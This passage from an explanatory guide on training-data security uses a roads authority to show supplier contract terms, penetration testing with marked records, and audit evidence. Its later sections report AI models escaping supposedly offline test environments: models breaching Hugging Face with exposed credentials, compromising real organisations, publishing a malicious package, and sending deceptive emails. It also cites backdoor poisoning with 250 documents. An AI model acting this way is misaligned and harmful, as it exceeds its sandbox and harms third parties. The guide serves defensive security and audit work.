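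The terms should depend on the supplier. Demanding a full security certificate from each of 50 paving firms would shut out the small ones and would not prevent false thickness figures. The paving firms need only give every clerk a personal account, report when a clerk leaves, and ban shared passwords. The labelling company holds data on every firm's repairs and should meet a recognised standard such as ISO/IEC 27001. The authority should check that the certificate covers the systems that handle the authority's photographs, since a company can certify just part of its business.

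A supplier has to report a breach before the affected data reaches a model. If the portal holds each new record for a week, a supplier with 30 days to report may do so only after training. A three-day deadline would leave time to act. The clause should cover changes to data as well as leaks, including those the supplier suspects but can't yet confirm. Otherwise, a supplier that takes "breach" to mean stolen personal data may not report that an intruder was able to edit labels. Mercor publicly confirmed its breach a week after the malicious release of LiteLLM, although it may have told customers sooner.

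Heavy fines for every reported breach could discourage the supplier from reporting breaches, so it makes more sense to penalise late notice than the breach itself.

A right to audit the labelling company's computers and run a penetration test on them would help. With a paving firm, the authority needs a right to evidence that the firm doesn't control, because an auditor who examined only a dishonest firm's computers would find nothing wrong with them. The contract should let the authority cut cores from any repair without warning and get delivery notes directly from the asphalt supplier.

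Subcontractors are easy to overlook. The labelling company may pass work to a second company that hires people through a third. The contract can require the company to name its subcontractors, get consent before adding one and hold them to the same terms. Paving firms should also disclose who owns them, so that the authority can apply the limit on shares to each owner.

As proof of provenance, the NSA and its partners advise customers to strongly consider requiring a formal certificate that a supplier's data contains no known compromised data. This is a weak promise, since a supplier that never checked can sign it honestly. The agencies' other suggestion, that suppliers describe how they filter their data and show test results, is better. The labelling company could include with each signed batch a record of which worker labelled each photograph and when, which version of the manual they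 used, and how often second labellers disagreed. The authority should be able to get these records for as long as it uses any model trained on the batch, even if the contract has ended.

A contract can also require the supplier to pay for collecting the data again if it turns out to be false. ISO treats this as sharing a risk, and notes that how much of the risk the supplier takes on depends on how clear and reliable the arrangement is. A small paving firm that had corrupted the joint records could go bankrupt before it had paid for a year of missed inspections, and the authority would still be responsible for the bridges.

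## What can a penetration test show about the protection of the data?

Many safeguards in the roads authority's risk register depend on settings that staff believe are working. For example, the portal manager believes accounts close when contracts end, and the data manager believes only two people can edit the labelling manual. In a penetration test, the authority hires people to try to break in and finds out which of these beliefs are wrong.

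### From the agreed scope to the retest

A test at the authority would go through six stages:

1. The authority and the testers agree in writing on the scope: which systems the testers may attack, when and how, and whom they should phone if something breaks.
2. The testers survey those systems. They list addresses, software versions, login pages and any passwords that people have left where others can read them.
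3. They try to get in, and then to reach the repair records from wherever they have landed.
4. They report each weakness, with the steps that led to it, its likely effect and a suggested fix.
5. The authority's engineers fix the weaknesses.
6. The testers repeat their successful attempts to see whether the fixes hold.

NIST's 2008 guide to security testing covers the first four stages under the names planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Surveying and attacking usually alternate, because a tester who gets into one machine can see others that were invisible from outside. The retest is worth paying for even when money is short, because an engineer can easily fix the one server named in the report and leave the same mistake on others.

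Other kinds of check answer different questions:

| Check | What happens | What the roads authority learns |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | A program compares the portal's software with a list of known flaws | Whether the portal runs a version with a known flaw |
| Penetration test | Testers try to get in and use the access they gain | Whether somebody could use a weakness to change repair records |
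| Red-team exercise | Testers pursue a goal by any agreed route, usually without warning most of the staff | Whether anyone would notice an attack on the bridge-joint labels and stop it |
| Audit | Auditors compare documents and practice with a set of rules | Whether the portal manager closed accounts on time all year |

A scan is cheap enough to run every night, but it wouldn't report a former clerk's account that still works, because nothing is wrong with the software. Scanners also need their own access, and the breach at Mercor began with a compromised scanner.

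### A scope that reaches the data

If the scope covers only the portal's website, the testers will miss most of the places where somebody could change a record. The risk register helps set priorities, and the scope should then cover every step a record takes from the firm's office to the training run.

| Part of the path | What the testers try |
|---|---|
| Portal | Submit a record in another firm's name, or for a repair that the authority never ordered |
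| Contractor accounts | Log in with an account whose contract has ended, or with a clerk's password but no security key |
| File storage | Change, delete or replace a stored file |
| Labelling tools | Edit the labelling manual through its link, or change another worker's label |
| Service credentials | Search scripts, backups and shared folders for programs' passwords, and see what each one allows |
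| Path into training | Add a file after the portal's checks, alter the list of hashes, or start a training run without the second approval |

The systems in the last two rows are the easiest to leave out, because few people outside the engineering team know they exist. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, advises auditors in its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) to verify that a developer's security testing covers its training pipelines and includes attempts at poisoning. It adds that standard tools for finding flaws in program code can't detect threats specific to AI.

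The testers could also try to replace the finished model with another one, which would make every check on the data irrelevant. OWASP recommends recording a fingerprint of the approved weights after training and comparing it before each release, which should stop the attempt.

The authority can give permission to test only its own systems. If the portal runs on a hosting company's machines, or the labelling company stores the photographs on its own, the testers need those companies' written consent too. They also need a paving firm's agreement to send its clerks a fake login page.

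### Testing with marked records

Testers shouldn't poison the model to show that they could. The authority can prepare marked records for them to use instead, which are invented, harmless and easy to find again.

Suppose the authority registers two invented paving firms and orders 50 invented pothole repairs from them, since the portal rejects records for repairs that nobody ordered. Each marked record has a random code in the remarks, and the authority keeps a private list of the records' places and dates in case the cleaning script strips the remarks. The other values are ordinary because the script may drop a record with an implausible thickness, and the authority might then credit its access controls with stopping a record that they had let through.

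Potholes are a safe choice for the marked records because the training set has 10,000 of them. If all 50 marked records accidentally ended up in the live set, the recorded defect rate for potholes would move by less than 0.2 percentage points. Fifty invented bridge joints would have a much larger effect.

The engineers then run a copy of the cleaning script and the pre-training checks, with the same versions and permissions as the real ones. The output goes to a separate training set that no live model uses, and the engineers search it for the marked records. Ten of the 50 records are a control. One of the invented firms submits them in the proper way, so they should appear in the training set. If they don't, either the search or the copied pipeline is faulty, and the engineers can't conclude anything from the absence of the other records.

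The results might look like this:

| Attempt, with ten marked records each | What happened | Marked records in the separate training set |
|---|---|---|
| An invented firm submits records properly (the control) | The portal accepted them | 10 |
| Testers upload from an account whose contract has ended | The portal refused and logged the attempt | 0 |
| Testers log in as one firm and submit in the other's name | The portal refused and logged the attempt, but nobody read the log for nine days | 0 |
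| Testers use the portal's database login to change stored findings | The database refused and logged the attempt | 10, all with their original findings |
| Testers use a password from an old copy of the cleaning script to add a file to the folder that the script reads | The storage accepted the file and logged nothing | 10 |

The fifth attempt revealed a serious weakness. The old script sat in a folder that every engineer could read, and its password let the testers add records that skipped the portal's checks and the week in the holding area. The hash check before training didn't catch them because the engineer who runs the script signs its output, so the signed list already included the testers' ten records and every hash matched. A second engineer who reran the script would have noticed the extra records only by starting from the portal's signed originals instead of the folder.

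The testers should describe the effect in terms the head of inspections can use. Anyone with this password can add invented bridge joints to the training set and mark them "sound". The set has 150 defective joints among 500, so adding 251 invented ones would bring the recorded defect rate below 20 percent and end joint inspections.

The test shows less about the official who approves each training run. Ten extra potholes among 10,000 would be too few to notice in a summary by type of repair, but 251 extra joints ought to stand out. To find out whether the official reads the summary, the authority would have to put a conspicuous change into one.

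The unread log is also a finding. The portal blocked that attempt, but a week in the holding area is of little use if staff take nine days to look at a warning.

### The fix and the retest

Before fixing anything, the authority should find out whether somebody else has already used the password. The storage logged nothing, so the engineers have to compare every record in last year's training set with the portal's list of uploads. Comparing 20,000 hashes takes seconds. Any record that isn't on the list came in by another route, and last year's model learned from it.

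The engineers then cancel the password, because deleting the old script would not be enough. LiteLLM learned this when it removed a leaked key from public view without cancelling it. The engineers also give the script a login that can read the folder but not write to it, make the script skip any file that isn't on the portal's signed list, and set the storage to log every new file.

In the retest, the testers first repeat the original attempt, which fails. This shows only that one password no longer works, so the authority gives them the script's current login, as if it had leaked too. They can't write files with it. Finally, an administrator puts a marked file into the folder, and the script skips it and raises an alarm.

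The testers should also recheck the control records. Suppose only eight of the ten arrive this time. The invented firm had corrected the missing two after uploading them, and the portal never added the corrected versions to its signed list. The fix would have dropped genuine corrections from all 50 contractors, and without the control records nobody would have noticed.

Afterwards the authority removes the marked records and closes the invented firms' accounts. It also gives the private list to the training official, so that the real training job can reject any marked records that remain.

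### Write access found outside the classroom

Testers search for exposed credentials early because people so often publish them by accident. In 2023 Lasso Security searched public code and found more than 1,500 Hugging Face tokens that still worked. Over 600 allowed writing as well as reading, and some belonged to organisations whose models had millions of downloads. Anyone who found a token with write access first could have replaced a model or dataset under a trusted name. Journalists found a similar weakness at Scale AI, where strangers could edit some documents.

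In July 2026, several models that OpenAI was testing breached Hugging Face, which had not authorised a test of its systems. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of the models, which had reduced safeguards, in an environment that should have had no internet access, but they escaped. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the models found publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials and combined them with flaws in the company's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the company's machines that process datasets. They also gained full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories.

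Neither Avcioglu nor The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* (2026) mentions any altered dataset. According to Hugging Face's analysis, the models were looking for the answers to their test. But an intruder who can run code on machines that process datasets can presumably change some of the data, so this is probably the closest public case to an outsider gaining write access to a major store of AI data. The models also used exposed credentials for accounts on four other services. Two of those accounts were read-only, which suggests the other two weren't.

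One of the ways in was a flaw in how Hugging Face's systems read HDF5 files, a common data format. The roads authority's portal reads photographs and spreadsheets from 50 firms, and a malformed file could exploit any similar flaw in the software that opens them. The test should therefore include uploading a harmless but malformed file, preferably to a copy of the portal, because the file may crash the portal.

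The speed of the attack also matters for how often the authority reviews its logs. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, which took place over roughly two and a half days at a rate of nearly five a minute. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the last action. An authority that reviews its logs once a week could miss such an attack until it was over.

### How auditors use a test as evidence

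Public auditors, who check how governments run services and spend money, increasingly find machine learning in the bodies they examine. The audit offices of Norway, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK have published a joint white paper on the subject, with a catalogue of audit questions and a tool for building questionnaires. According to *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement by Germany's Bundesrechnungshof, it was the first white paper on auditing such algorithms that several countries had agreed on.

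In *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, Beckstrom summarises the white paper for the Norwegian office. He names data security as a risk and asks whether an agency can still maintain its model once outside consultants leave. The UK's National Audit Office warns in its own summary that public bodies often depend on commercial suppliers and may take on a model without understanding how to maintain it. Both summaries are mostly about fairness, documentation and whether the model does its job, and neither mentions data from contractors or deliberate manipulation by outsiders.

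One of Beckstrom's points is still useful against manipulation. He says that good documentation makes a model reproducible, and that an auditor who knows enough about machine learning can test whether it is. At the roads authority, an auditor could retrain the model from the portal's signed originals and compare its weights with those of the live model. If somebody had added records to the folder between the portal and the cleaning script, the weights would differ.

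The Swiss Federal Audit Office's guide *Artificial Intelligence Audit* (May 2026) suggests that auditors ask whether an agency has protected its training data and data sources against unauthorised access and manipulation. It also recommends regular security reviews while a system is in use, to ward off attacks and "manipulation by third parties". A penetration test with marked records would answer the question about access directly. Whether "manipulation" includes a contractor's false report is open to interpretation, much as it is in the EU AI Act.

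The Cloud Security Alliance advises auditors to inspect documents, including penetration test results, for a sample of a developer's models, and to check that the developer retests a model after repairing it. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* lists a record of testing by independent specialists as the evidence to look for.

An auditor should read the scope and date of a penetration test report before the findings. A report without findings may mean that the safeguards are good, or that the testers spent their time elsewhere, such as on the login page. The auditor can compare the systems in scope with those the data passes through, and ask why any are missing. The auditor should also check who confirmed each fix, because the engineer who made a fix should not be the one to confirm that it works.

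The auditor's one advantage over the testers is time. If the testers try to log in with one expired account and fail, they have checked only that account. An auditor can compare the end dates of all the contracts that ended last year with the dates the portal closed the accounts.

### What a clean result leaves open

A penetration test shows the state of the system on the days of the test. In spring 2026, 18 days passed between the Trivy team's first, incomplete replacement of its credentials and the attack that used the ones it had missed. An organisation that tested on one random day a year would have about a 5 percent chance of testing during a period that long. The authority can improve its chances by testing a couple of months before the yearly training run, which leaves time for a fix and a retest, and again after any large change to the portal.

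The testers will also miss things. If they have a 70 percent chance of finding each weakness and the portal has five, they have only a 17 percent chance of finding all five. Hiring a different team each year helps, because another team will look in different places. Weaknesses outside the agreed scope will also go unfound, and an attacker won't keep to that scope.

Suppliers may refuse a test. A labelling company that serves twenty customers on the same servers has a fair reason to, because one customer's testers might see the other customers' data. The authority can instead ask for a recent report by an independent tester, as long as the scope includes the systems that handle its photographs, or for a test on a separate copy of those systems. Auditors are likely to ask about suppliers as well. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* includes a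 question on how a customer assesses its third-party providers.

If the company refuses both, the authority can still mix photographs with known answers into each batch, as it does to check individual labellers. Without other evidence, it should leave the company's risk score unchanged, because a refusal doesn't prove weakness or provide reassurance.

Auditors can also be refused access. The UK government has published research suggesting that regulators may have a role in ensuring that auditors get enough access to systems. For now, access depends mostly on what the contract allows.

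A penetration test would not reveal the authority's largest risk, a firm lying about its own repairs, because the firm has permission to submit records.

A red-team exercise can test the safeguards against such lies, if the authority allows it. Suppose the authority's engineers know of ten defective joints that they are about to repair, and a trusted inspector deliberately records these as "sound". If second inspectors then revisit 30 of the 360 joints recorded as sound, they have a just under 60 percent chance of catching at least one of the ten. The second inspectors must not know about the exercise, and the authority must correct the ten findings before any training run.

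A penetration test that finds no gaps doesn't show that the model is free of poisoning. If somebody added poisoned records two years ago through a gap that the authority has since closed, the testers will find no gap, but the model will still carry the effect. Testing the model itself is a separate and harder task, partly because the inner structure of most models is too complex for people to interpret, as Fraunhofer HHI's *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (2022) notes.

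### Testers are third parties too

For a few weeks, the testers have test accounts, some real passwords and a map of the systems. At the end, they have a list of weaknesses that the authority hasn't fixed yet. That list would be valuable to an attacker. The testers can also do damage themselves by mistake.

Such a mistake can affect organisations outside the test, as happened in May 2026 at Irregular, a company with about 35 employees that tests the hacking skills of AI models for their developers. Its test environment was supposed to have no internet access, and the models had been told it had none. It did have access, and the models attacked real organisations as though these were part of the exercise.

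Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Anthropic's models then compromised three real organisations with simple methods such as guessing weak passwords, and that one model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An OpenAI model compromised a website because the site had the same name as the invented target. Irregular said its incidents with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all came from the same fault, but in early August it would not tell Martin whether other clients were affected.

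In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had also broken into three companies' systems in the same tests. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular had told the affected developers in late July, but the public learned of the incidents in stages over seven weeks. She treats the incidents mainly as a failure of supplier management, which seems right. Four of the largest AI developers relied on the same small company, so a single misconfiguration affected all of them.

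These were tests of AI models, and nobody altered any training data. They are still relevant to the roads authority's test because the testers' own set-up failed and harmed strangers. The scope should list exact addresses whose owners the authority has confirmed, since two sites can share a name. The testers' machines should be unable to connect to anything else, whatever instructions the people or AI agents using them have received. Someone at the authority should also monitor the testers' connections during the test. Experts told CNBC that such monitoring could have caught Irregular's open connection in time, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*.

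The contract with the testers needs the same terms as any other supplier's, including prompt notice of mistakes. The testers' accounts should expire on the last day of the test, and the authority should replace every real password they have used or found. It should store the report where the portal's administrators can't read it, because one of them may be responsible for a weakness it describes.

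### Government-led exercises

A commercial tester can tell a roads authority whether a former clerk could get in. It is much harder to tell the developer of a leading language model whether a foreign intelligence service could get in, because few private testers have such a service's skill or patience. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend that the US government organise exercises on the most advanced AI systems. Teams from its intelligence agencies would test the security of developers' infrastructure, and private companies that specialise in machine-learning security would try to poison the models.

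The best argument for such exercises may be that they would combine two kinds of evidence that are now separate. Souly and colleagues showed that 250 documents can plant a backdoor, but they put the documents into the training set themselves. Penetration testers find ways into storage but normally stop before anyone trains a model. An exercise could introduce marked data through a break-in or a planted web page, then follow it through a developer's real filters and into a model that nobody would release. This would show how often a whole attack succeeds. A developer has little commercial reason to pay for such an exercise, and even less to publish the result.

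There are serious objections to government testing. An intelligence agency that tests a developer's systems learns how to get into them, and customers in other countries may doubt that it will use the knowledge only for defence. Governments would probably keep many of the results secret, so the tests would help few besides the developers involved. Government involvement also does not prevent accidents. Martin reports that during an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model planted malicious code in a real software project and sent deceptive emails to real developers. The institute had given the model internet access.

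Those objections are mostly about how to run the exercises, and a government could meet some of them by having testers work on a sealed copy of a developer's pipeline and by publishing at least the success rates. A more modest version would help a small body like the roads authority more. If 30 authorities use the same portal software, a national cyber security agency could test it once for all of them, and each authority would then only need to test its own accounts, passwords and path into training.
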